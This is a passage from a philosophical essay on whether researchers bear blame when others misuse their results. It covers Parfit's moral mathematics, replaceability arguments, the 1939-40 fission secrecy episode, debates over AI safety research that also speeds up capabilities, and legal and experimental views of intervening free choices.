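In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues against what he calls the share-of-the-total view: when people produce a result together, each counts as having produced an equal part of it. This reasoning underlies the idea that blame can be divided among contributors, so that each of five bears a fifth of it and each of five thousand bears almost none.

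Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift that saves them, and four people besides you are ready to do it. If you join them, your equal share of the hundred lives saved is twenty. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten other people by yourself. On the share-of-the-total view, you should join, since twenty is more than ten. But the ten people then die unnecessarily, because the other four would have saved the miners without you.

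In another version, only you and three others can reach the platform, and the lift works only with all four of you. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred miners is twenty-five, so the view implies that you should leave, even though fifty more people would then die than if you stayed. Parfit concludes that you should ignore shares and consider what would happen if you acted differently.

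The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose the company used only three methods and needed all three, and the attack killed 900 people. If any one of the researchers had withheld her method, all 900 would have lived, so each should count all 900 deaths as hers, rather than 300. The total is still 900, not 2,700, because none of the three caused the deaths without the others' help.

Parfit defines an act as harming people only if they would have been better off had the person acted differently. By this definition, none of the five researchers harms anyone, because their contributions are redundant. Neither do two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, if either bullet would have killed him. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that the gunmen do nothing wrong. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference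 by itself.

Parfit then limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, Fred Astaire would count as one of the killers, because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Astaire had acted differently. In the gunmen's case, the smallest group is the two gunmen. With the five methods there is no single smallest group, because any three researchers could have left the company short by withholding their work. Parfit notices the same problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs four. In such cases he turns to what people knew or had reason to believe.

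The researchers also differ from the people Parfit condemns in what they knew. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that adds imperceptibly to the pain of a thousand victims. He argues that each torturer still acts very wrongly. But the principle he relies on applies only to people who know that they will cause suffering if enough of them act that way. The five researchers did not know this about their methods. Parfit's argument rules out the excuse that one paper made no difference, but it does not show that publishing the paper was wrong.

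*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection to Parfit: if a harmless act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, then mere participation matters morally, which seems inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intentional participation in something people do together, but the five researchers were not doing anything together.

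Another of Parfit's points does not depend on the dispute about groups. When the researcher decides whether to publish, she cannot know that the company will have more methods than it needs, and hers might be the third of three. Suppose she estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that her paper will be decisive in an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths. Parfit allows that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he thinks a nuclear engineer must not ignore the same chance of killing a million. The researcher should likewise count the ten expected deaths, though they wouldn't settle whether to publish, since cheaper medical models might save far more lives.

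### What dilution gets right

Still, there is some support for the idea that each contributor bears less responsibility when there are many. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. People's ordinary judgements could be wrong, but we would need a good reason to ignore them altogether in a theory of responsibility.

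Larger contributions also seem to deserve more weight. Braham and van Hees imagine two firms dumping poison in a river where one litre is enough to kill all the fish. The first firm dumps two litres and the second dumps half a litre. Braham and van Hees give the first firm 4/5 of the causal contribution and the second 1/5. The second firm could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by stopping, so it is in much the same position as the researcher who published A. If she had published both A and B, the same measure would raise her share from 1/5 to 2/5.

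Somebody may also have to divide the compensation for a harm among the people who contributed to it. Parfit's rescue cases do not show how to do this, because they concern what a person should do beforehand. Even when compensation is being divided, the number of contributors does not always limit what one of them owes. Chockler and Halpern point to the American doctrine of joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from one wrongdoer if the other cannot pay.

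Unlike a bill, blame has no fixed total to divide. If the company had added a sixth method of the same kind from a stranger's paper, the researcher's share would have fallen from 1/5 to 1/6 and her degree of responsibility from 1/3 to 1/4. Her paper would have been less important to the attack, but her conduct would have been no better, because she would have known the same things and taken the same care.

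### Results that are causes of almost everything

Very general results raise the opposite problem. Developers train nearly all modern AI models using backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors. If no other procedure would have worked, the attack could not have happened without backpropagation, so it is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, three times the figure for A. It is also a cause of AI tools for designing vaccines, and of almost everything else in the field. If these numbers measured blame, the people who developed backpropagation would be more to blame for the attack than someone who published a method specifically for biological models.

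Baron and colleagues discuss a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because there could have been no fire without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. But the lightning came much closer to being sufficient, because it made a fire very likely, while forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

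Backpropagation is like the oxygen. A paper with complete instructions for making a virus more contagious is more like the lightning, at least if people who want to use it already have the equipment and skill. The researcher's training method is in between, though probably nearer to the oxygen, because the attackers still needed a company to build a model, and much else. For a researcher wondering whether a result is dangerous, closeness to sufficiency is usually the more helpful measure, because it depends on how much an attacker would still lack after reading the paper.

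Even a large causal contribution does not determine how much blame a person deserves. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would have overridden his, stays silent. The two officers have equal causal shares on their measure, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible because he failed to use his authority. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, although moral judgements need both. Under these definitions, a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, yet he may deserve no blame.

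They measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected her act to have, given what she believed or ought to have believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The researcher who published F, the method that the company read about but never used, is like a marksman with a blank. If the researcher who published A knew the same things and took the same care, it is hard to see why anyone should blame her more for publishing, even though only A helped to kill people.

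## Does it matter that someone else would have made the discovery?

The researcher who published method A could point to four other methods that already existed. Scientists more often argue that if they had not published a discovery, somebody else soon would have. This is often true in AI, where many people work on similar problems with similar tools.

The excuse that someone else would have made the discovery conflates three claims: that the harm would have happened eventually, that it would have happened just as soon, and that publishing was therefore permissible. The evidence often supports only the first. That alone is a weak excuse, since the fact that a victim would have died eventually does not excuse a murder.

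### An excuse that fits almost any crime

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, since there is always somebody else willing to do it.

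Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, doesn't think we can answer the scientist's argument by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The scientist is proposing only that people should accept weapons jobs when an equally good replacement would otherwise take them. If everyone followed that rule, the same weapons would exist as before.

Glover finds the appeal to side effects more promising. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, while a rival who wanted it might not have chosen anything useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues, whereas unsuccessful applicants will only complain about the lack of jobs. But side effects can favour either choice, and Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting.

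According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, Glover holds that an act is not wrong if choosing it really makes no difference, side effects included. Many people cannot accept this. Glover names their view after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Thomas Douglas similarly suggests that even a researcher whose own contribution is insignificant may have a reason not to join a group that together enables misuse, just as people may have a reason to limit their carbon footprint although one person's emissions hardly matter.

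Glover's objection to Solzhenitsyn's principle is that other people may suffer so that we can keep our own hands clean. In an example from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and a visitor can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. Glover thinks a visitor who could not bring himself to do it might have an admirable character and still make the wrong decision.

In Bernard Williams's example, a visitor can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty die if he refuses. A researcher who withholds a result that would do more harm than good causes no such loss, because if a rival publishes it, the world is no worse off than if she had published it herself. If her choice makes no difference, she has one less reason not to publish, but her only remaining reason to publish is what she gains personally.

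### What eighteen months cost

Usually the choice does make some difference, because the rival would have published later. Suppose that publishing a result raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people from 0.01% to 0.05%. The increase is 0.0004, so each year of extra risk costs 0.0004 × 10,000,000 = 4,000 expected deaths. If a rival would have published the same result 18 months later, the researcher has added a year and a half of this risk, or 1.5 × 4,000 = 6,000 expected deaths. The numbers are invented, but they show how the cost depends on her lead:

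| Time until a rival would have published | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|
| 20 years | about 80,000 |
| 18 months | 6,000 |
| 2 months | about 670 |
| 1 day | about 11 |

The expected harm from a researcher's discovery is smaller if a rival would have made it anyway, but it is never zero. Making the discovery even one day earlier carries about a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people, ten times the toll in Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer.

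The researcher will not know her lead exactly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival would publish within two months, a 40% chance that it would take 18 months, and a 10% chance that it would take ten years. Her average lead is then about 20 months, and the expected number of deaths from her publication is about 6,700, ten times the number for the most likely case, a two-month lead. More than half of these expected deaths come from the 10% chance that nobody else would have published for ten years. So a scientist can be right that somebody else will *probably* publish soon and still badly underestimate the expected deaths from her own publication.

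The calculation assumes that the danger ends on a date she does not affect, such as when a general defence against engineered viruses is ready. In that case, publishing 18 months earlier adds 18 months of danger. But if work on a defence starts only when the result becomes public, and takes five years, the world faces five years of danger whoever publishes, and her publishing earlier only makes them start sooner. Anyone who uses the replaceability excuse therefore has to say what would prompt work on a defence to start.

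A rival reduces the benefits of publishing as well as the harms. If the method also leads to medicines that save 5,000 lives a year, publishing 18 months before the rival saves 7,500 people and leads to 6,000 expected deaths, while publishing two months before saves about 830 and leads to about 670. Publishing does more good than harm in both cases, but it would do more harm than good in both if the medicines saved only 3,000 lives a year. As long as the rival would publish the same thing in the same way, a shorter lead reduces the benefits and harms in proportion, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

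If someone else would soon have published the same result, a researcher's decision to publish makes less difference to the world. Her own reward does not shrink in the same way, because the credit goes to whoever publishes first, even by a week. So the more replaceable her result is, the larger the share her career makes up of what still depends on her choice. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a scientist in a race says that the race makes her decision unimportant.

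### The fission secret, 1939–40

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) draws on letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct how physicists in 1939 used the excuse that someone else would make the discovery anyway. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried for years that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. In January 1939 he heard that scientists had discovered uranium fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and Szilard wanted to keep any such finding out of print. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" when he heard the idea.

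On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In an account printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he later recalled telling Joliot that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. As Weart describes the letter, Szilard was more tentative, writing that perhaps somebody should take steps to prevent publication and that he would cable if he and his colleagues agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

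According to Weart, only one group besides Joliot's was doing a similar experiment, Fermi and Szilard's at Columbia. Joliot's team and Fermi both believed that scientists everywhere were chasing this result. The Columbia group had the same answer by mid-March, so the discovery certainly did not depend on the French. But the Columbia physicists, the only people who could have published in place of the French, then agreed to delay their papers.

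One important number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still secret. By early April Szilard and his friends had gathered a good deal of support for keeping it secret. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, two leading British physicists promised to help, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Authors would still send their work to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print it yet.

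Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. That work concerned delayed neutrons, which were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot's team also refused because they disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit, and then funding, to whoever broke it. On 7 April they submitted an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research on nuclear energy began in both countries.

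So the belief that someone else would publish helped to bring that about. Joliot's team in Paris treated their rivals' behaviour as fixed, when the rivals were waiting to see what his team would do. A scientist who can still talk to the rivals she expects to publish first cannot yet excuse herself by saying that they would have published anyway.

Secrecy was more effective the following year. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, decided to keep it secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American value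 might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* that the Germans abandoned graphite because the purest their industry made in quantity really did contain too much boron, which absorbs neutrons, and not because of a mistaken measurement. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron in 1941. The army mentioned it in its February 1942 review but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and could put their orders ahead of everyone else's. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans might have learned from Fermi's number that purer graphite was worth having, but they would still have lacked the coke, so the secret probably delayed them less than Weart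 supposed.

Keeping quiet also failed when some scientists did not know that their results needed to be kept secret. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route without seeing its connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement.

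Thomas Douglas's first reply to the excuse is that individual scientists can sometimes slow a field down, citing the year-long pause in research on transmissible bird flu that began in 2012. Breit's committee is at least as good an example. But both delays came from agreements, and one scientist's silence would have achieved much less.

### How soon would a rival publish now?

When one group makes a discovery in 2026, a rival may be only days behind. That October, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had built many other results on it. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on 16 October. If either company had withheld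 its proof, the world would probably have had the other's within weeks.

This case is close to the extreme, because the hypothesis was famous and any laboratory with a strong enough model had a reason to test it. By contrast, a cheaper way to train biological design models might interest only a handful of groups. Simultaneous discoveries also attract attention, while results that a second laboratory would have needed five years to find go unnoticed.

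*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example of slow discovery. This simple trick, getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, can make models much better at some tasks. Yet it took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model. Far more people, and AI systems too, now look for such tricks, so a similar one would probably not stay obscure for as long.

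Another rough measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind. But their developers can read what other laboratories publish and study the products they release, so the gap measures how fast they catch up when they can learn from others' work. They could take longer to find a method that nobody had published.

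### When a model can rediscover a withheld result

Once AI models can make discoveries, how long a secret lasts depends on who could ask a model to solve the problem, as well as on who else is working on it. Suppose the researcher in the running case keeps her training method to herself, but a leading closed model could work it out on request. Somebody still has to think of asking, and the model's developer can block or monitor dangerous requests. Those protections are much weaker once an open-weight model has the same ability, because its users can remove the safeguards. If open models trail closed ones by six months, her silence might keep the method out of wide reach for roughly that long, preventing 2,000 expected deaths on the invented figures above.

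Withholding a result could achieve less if the researcher reveals that she has a secret, because a hint shows others where to look. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked. *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how they started from an official report and extrapolated "into dangerous territory" wherever their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript. A capable AI model might need less of a hint and much less time. That may be why Anthropic and OpenAI did not even name the algorithms when they announced in December 2026 that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

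A dangerous result that is easy to rediscover is more likely to come out anyway, but withholding it for even a few months can give enough time to warn the people who have to prepare a defence. The delay is worth much less if nobody uses it, so a researcher who withholds a result that models will soon find should probably still tell someone.

### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

AI safety researchers have argued about replaceability for years, because their results often also make AI more capable. They worry mainly about AI escaping human control, but a more capable model can also be more useful to an attacker.

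The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped to develop it to get models to do what people want, and it also made the models much better products. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, argues in a passage quoted by Conjecture that RLHF made little difference to progress. He says that other techniques worked nearly as well, and that it became more and more certain that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway.

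Conjecture replies that a technique can seem obvious to its inventor but to hardly anyone else. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the cutting edge of the field and they faced little commercial pressure, so they would not necessarily have found every good idea quickly. Conjecture also argues that if every safety researcher excused small accelerations in this way, the total effect would be large. Thomas Douglas makes much the same point about science in general, arguing that because discoveries build on earlier ones, even a slight delay may have large effects later.

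Conjecture also argues that a small push early on an exponential curve brings catastrophe significantly closer, but this is less clear. If AI capability doubles every year, a one-off improvement of 5% brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, however far away it is. The shift is larger for later milestones only if the improvement also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investment. If a rival would have found the same improvement two months later, milestones after that date hardly move.

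The claim that small accelerations add up holds up better. A hundred improvements of 5% would bring the milestones forward by seven years, provided that nobody else would have made them. Glover uses an example to challenge the view that a small enough contribution counts for nothing. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but together they leave the whole village without lunch.

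*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* criticizes the caution that arguments like Conjecture's encourage. It distinguishes government limits on AI and agreements between companies from what it calls individual withdrawal, in which people who worry about AI leave the field or stop publishing. A government limit can bind everyone, but withdrawal removes only the people who care about the danger. The essay predicts that less careful people would then build the most powerful systems, that there would be fewer jobs in safety research, and that governments would stop listening to warnings because no leading AI researcher would be giving them. In return, AI would arrive slightly later. The essay does not estimate how much later, although its whole comparison of the harms and benefits of withdrawal depends on this.

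A commenter on the essay uses the replaceability argument to support silence instead of publication. Suppose you have an idea that matters for building advanced AI, and that others are bound to discover if it is correct. You can keep quiet until somebody else publishes it, then discuss it freely. Waiting loses you little if that happens soon, and otherwise it delays the idea's spread.

The commenter seems to me right about individual results, at least when publishing them would do more harm than good. The essay is more convincing about careers. Someone who holds back one paper stays in the field and can still warn people and influence colleagues, whereas someone who leaves gives up most of that. But secrecy also has drawbacks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default, and a participant quoted in the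 essay came to think it had been too cautious about sharing them with other safety researchers.

Conjecture gives two further reasons for restraint. Researchers gain money and prestige by making AI more capable, so they will find reasons to do it more easily than reasons not to. Any one group can also go ahead without the others' agreement. Conjecture therefore wants overwhelming evidence, not just a plausible argument, before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of safety. That standard is probably too high, since withholding safety research is risky too, but people should certainly distrust an argument when they stand to gain from believing it.

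### Should a careful person fill the post?

Some people go further than saying their work makes no difference and claim it makes things better. They argue that if a company is going to hire someone to build a dangerous system, a careful person should take the job before a careless one does.

This assumes that the company has a fixed number of posts. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms instead hire every qualified person they can find. A careful engineer who joins such a firm does not keep a careless one out, because the firm hires both. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once promoted the idea of replaceability but came to give it less weight, partly because a skilled job often stays empty if the best candidate refuses it (Todd 2015, *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*). The more unusual someone's skills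 are, the weaker her claim that her work would have happened without her.

A careful person also has to stay careful and have some influence. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as possible without being fired, and warns that constant pretence may corrupt the rest of the scientist's character. The commenter who recommended waiting suggests, more practically, that anyone who joins an AI company to make it safer should keep checking what she is actually working on, whether she is arguing for what she meant to argue for, and whether her colleagues are changing her views in ways she would not endorse.

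A careful researcher who fills the only vacancy keeps a careless one out of it. This may justify taking the job, but it does not justify publishing a dangerous result, because her paper does not stop a careless rival from publishing a more detailed one. She would do some good if she published first without the steps an attacker would need and the rival then lost interest. She would need evidence that the rival would lose interest, since in a competitive field a rival might just as easily fill in the missing steps and publish them.

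## Does the misuser's free choice relieve the researcher?

The researcher in the running case can argue that other people chose to kill, which is a better defence than replaceability. The attackers understood what they were doing, nobody forced or deceived them, and they could have stopped at any point. Nothing in her paper made them want to hurt anyone. The paper may be a cause of the attack under the NESS test, but the attackers' births probably are too, and nobody blames a murderer's parents for having had a child. If only the attackers are responsible for the deaths, it doesn't matter how useful her method was or whether anyone else would have found it.

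### The rule that a free choice breaks the chain

Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. The best-known account comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under their rule, a person who creates a dangerous situation is normally not responsible for the resulting harm if someone else, acting independently, makes a free, deliberate and informed decision to exploit it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes how the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed this principle in a case about a drug user who had injected himself. Because the decision was his own, the defendant had not legally caused the injection.

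The rule applies only after someone has shown that the first act was one of the causes. Some such limit on responsibility is clearly necessary. In *Causation in the Law*, his 2005 entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré imagines a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but nobody thinks the doctor should answer for it.

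Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying, B, acting independently of A, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say B caused the fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say A caused it, although A's conduct is the same in both versions.

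Honoré defends the rule by describing what would happen to praise without it. A student who passes an exam could not have done so without parents, teachers, a doctor and whoever paid the grant. If they were all equally responsible, the success would not be especially the student's, and people would lose the sense that their achievements and failures are their own. This is a good reason to say that the killing was the attackers' act and not the researcher's, but a weaker reason to say that she has nothing to answer for, because a teacher can deserve some credit for a student's success without taking any away from the student.

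### Two exceptions

A wrongdoer's free choice does not protect someone who had a duty to guard against it. American courts once held that landlords were not liable when strangers committed crimes against their tenants. *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, from the legal-education publisher CALI, credits a 1970 case, *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue*, with starting to change this. In the same year the House of Lords held that a British government department could be liable to the owner of a yacht vandalised by young offenders in its charge. Lord Reid, quoted in *Third Party Intervention in Tort*, said it had never been the law that human action always breaks the chain of causation. He added that in many everyday cases one of the links is a deliberate act.

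The landlord controlled the building and the department had custody of the offenders. The researcher has no comparable control over the attackers. The company, which decides who may use its model, is more like the landlord.

The other exception covers people who knowingly supply the means. Someone who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder is an accomplice, however freely the buyer then chooses to shoot. An entry also called *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, considers a seller whose customer could easily have found another gun. It points out that which gun the killer actually used matters in the law of complicity, so the seller can still count as having contributed. Hart and Honoré did not regard this kind of help as straightforwardly causal, but even under their rule, the law can hold the seller responsible as an accomplice despite the killer's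 free choice.

The researcher published her paper without knowing of any plan to misuse it or anyone who intended to. At most, she knew that somebody might misuse her method one day. She would be in the gun seller's position if the attackers had written to her for help with the method and she had guessed their purpose and still answered.

Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, eds., 2013), discusses someone who takes a job as a bartender and can foresee that, however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Uniacke proposes that we are responsible for the harm another person does if we can reasonably foresee it and we provide the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that we must consider the harm before acting and answer for it afterwards, and that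 we deserve some blame unless we have a justification or an excuse. A careful bartender presumably has a justification. A researcher may have one too, but she must be able to give it, and the fact that someone else chose to misuse her results is not enough.

### How expectable was the choice?

*Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that Hart and Honoré's rule does not even fit the decisions of the courts. In one recent English case, *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover while he slept, leaving him severely disfigured and in constant pain. After doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal, and received it. His decision was deliberate and informed, and so was that of the Belgian doctors. Yet the Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that the woman had caused his death. (The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with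 intent.)

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, on whom *Novus Actus and Beyond* relies, rejected the rule's assumption that a voluntary act can belong to only one person. He thought it ordinary for one person to cause another's voluntary act, and compared this to pulling a trigger. If slight pressure is enough to make someone act, that person's own character explains most of what happens, but if the pressure has to be overwhelming, the act belongs partly to whoever applied it. The victim in *Wallace* had endured months of painful treatment in the hope of recovering, so his decision to die was largely his attacker's doing. Feinberg also held that the more predictable an act is, the less likely it is to break the chain of causation, whether or not it is voluntary.

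Feinberg's trigger test favours the researcher, since she did nothing to prompt the attackers. His point about expectable acts may count against her. If several groups were known to want a biological weapon and lacked only an affordable model, an attack would have been much more expectable, and the attackers' free choice would relieve her of less responsibility.

The court cases are also of limited use in judging the researcher, because the courts were deciding how far responsibility for a wrong extends. The woman in *Wallace* had already committed a terrible crime, and even A in the forest had thrown a lighted cigarette into dry plants. Whether the researcher did anything wrong by publishing is still an open question, and we cannot settle it with a rule about intervening acts.

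### Does the attackers' guilt reduce hers?

Blame has no fixed total, as the case of the five methods showed, so a murderer's guilt does not reduce anyone else's. The defence seems persuasive partly because the attackers are so guilty that no blame appears to be left for others. The entry on Gardner's website describes a similar mistake about causation, the idea that the more one defendant contributed to a harm, the less another did. A hired killer who pulls the trigger contributes as much to the death as he would have if nobody had hired him.

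The gun seller's blame does not depend on the killer's either. Suppose a court convicts both, and psychiatrists then discover that the killer was insane and not to blame. The seller does not become more guilty, because what he knew and did has not changed. So the attackers' guilt does not reduce the researcher's. This does not mean that she is guilty, and if she took reasonable care, she may not be.

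The attackers' choice still matters in two ways. Because they chose to kill, they committed murder, while the researcher was at worst careless about a danger, which is a different and much smaller wrong. Their choice also affects how much care she owed. People can usually assume that strangers will not commit murder; otherwise nobody could sell kitchen knives. That assumption becomes less reasonable as evidence of a particular danger grows and as the number of people who could die increases.

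### How people assign blame in experiments

Hart and Honoré believed their rule reflected common sense, but their evidence was their own feeling for how people talk. Summers reports that the psychologists McClure and colleagues later tested the rule by giving people versions of the forest-fire story. As Hart and Honoré had predicted, people gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to wind that did the same.

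Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, varied whether an event in a sequence was intentional and how early it came. People rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events, and rated later events higher than earlier ones. In a second experiment, they also gave higher ratings to acts whose results were easier to foresee. The attackers acted last and intended the deaths, so people would almost certainly blame them most.

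That does not mean people would excuse everyone else. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, told 90 people in the UK about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman called Veronica. She dies of her injuries. The participants rated both men from 0 to 100:

| Average rating | Adam, who gave the instructions | Ben, who attacked her |
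|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Blame | 83.4 | 91.0 |
| Punishment deserved | 79.9 | 87.7 |

Ben's free choice lowered Adam's blame only slightly, if at all. The two blame ratings add up to more than 174, so people who could rate the men freely did not treat blame as a fixed quantity. (The participants also had to divide 100 points between the men in a separate task, and the combined results again put Ben ahead.)

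In a second study, some of the 99 participants read that Veronica survived the attack with a damaged leg, which later caused her to fall and die. These participants gave both men lower ratings for causal responsibility and punishment, but not significantly lower ratings for blame. In a third study, which varied what each man intended, people judged Adam less harshly if he had not intended her death, whatever Ben intended.

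Adam is a poor stand-in for the researcher, because he wanted an attack and planned it with the man who carried it out. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) comes closer to her case. In three experiments, people considered those who make a harm possible less responsible than those who bring it about, and thought the enablers liable to shorter prison sentences and lower fines. People would therefore probably blame the researcher much less than the attackers, but we cannot tell how much less from these experiments, none of which was about AI.

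The experiments also cannot show that people's judgements are correct. Summers stresses that a principle can explain how people assign causes without justifying the way they do it, and Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that we may no longer want common sense about causes to govern us once we understand it. The experiments are still evidence against anyone who defends the researcher by saying that everybody knows a free choice clears those who acted earlier of blame, because the participants who blamed Adam did not think so.

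Another experiment suggests a problem with using causes to settle blame. Knobe and Fraser described a receptionist who keeps pens for administrative assistants, while professors have to buy their own. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later she needs to write down a message but has none left. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement was 2.2 that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 that the assistant did, although both had done the same thing. According to Summers, some psychologists think people first blame the professor and therefore call him the cause, while others think breaking a rule makes it easier to imagine the act not happening. If the first explanation is right, it is circular to argue that the researcher is not to blame because the attackers were "the real cause". People would be calling the attackers the cause because they already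 blamed them.

### The company in between

The company's choices, like the attackers', came between the researcher's paper and the deaths. The company chose to use her method, build the model and release it. It could have tested the model for dangerous abilities, checked who its customers were, or blocked certain requests.

Hart and Honoré's rule gives no clear answer about the company. In the first edition of their book, an intervening act counted as voluntary only if the person intended the consequence that followed, and the company intended no deaths. In the second edition they called this a mistake and, as Summers explains, required only that the person treat the situation as an opportunity for some course of conduct. The company treated her method as an opportunity, so under the revised rule its decision might break the chain of causation, at least if it knew enough about what the model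 could do.

The law's treatment of medical mistakes is a better comparison. *Novus Actus and Beyond* notes that when someone injures a victim and a doctor's negligence makes the injury worse, courts often hold the first person responsible for the outcome and still treat the doctor as a possible wrongdoer. Likewise, a company that carelessly released a dangerous model would be to blame, but that would not automatically clear anyone who had acted wrongly earlier.

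Even so, the company's power to add safeguards changes the researcher's position, because it affects what she could reasonably expect. A developer has to use her method before an attacker can. The developer will know things about the finished model that she cannot know, and she can't install a filter on a model that does not exist yet. But Thomas Douglas's condition for leaving misuse to regulators applies to developers too, so she may leave most of the danger to them only if they are actually dealing with it.

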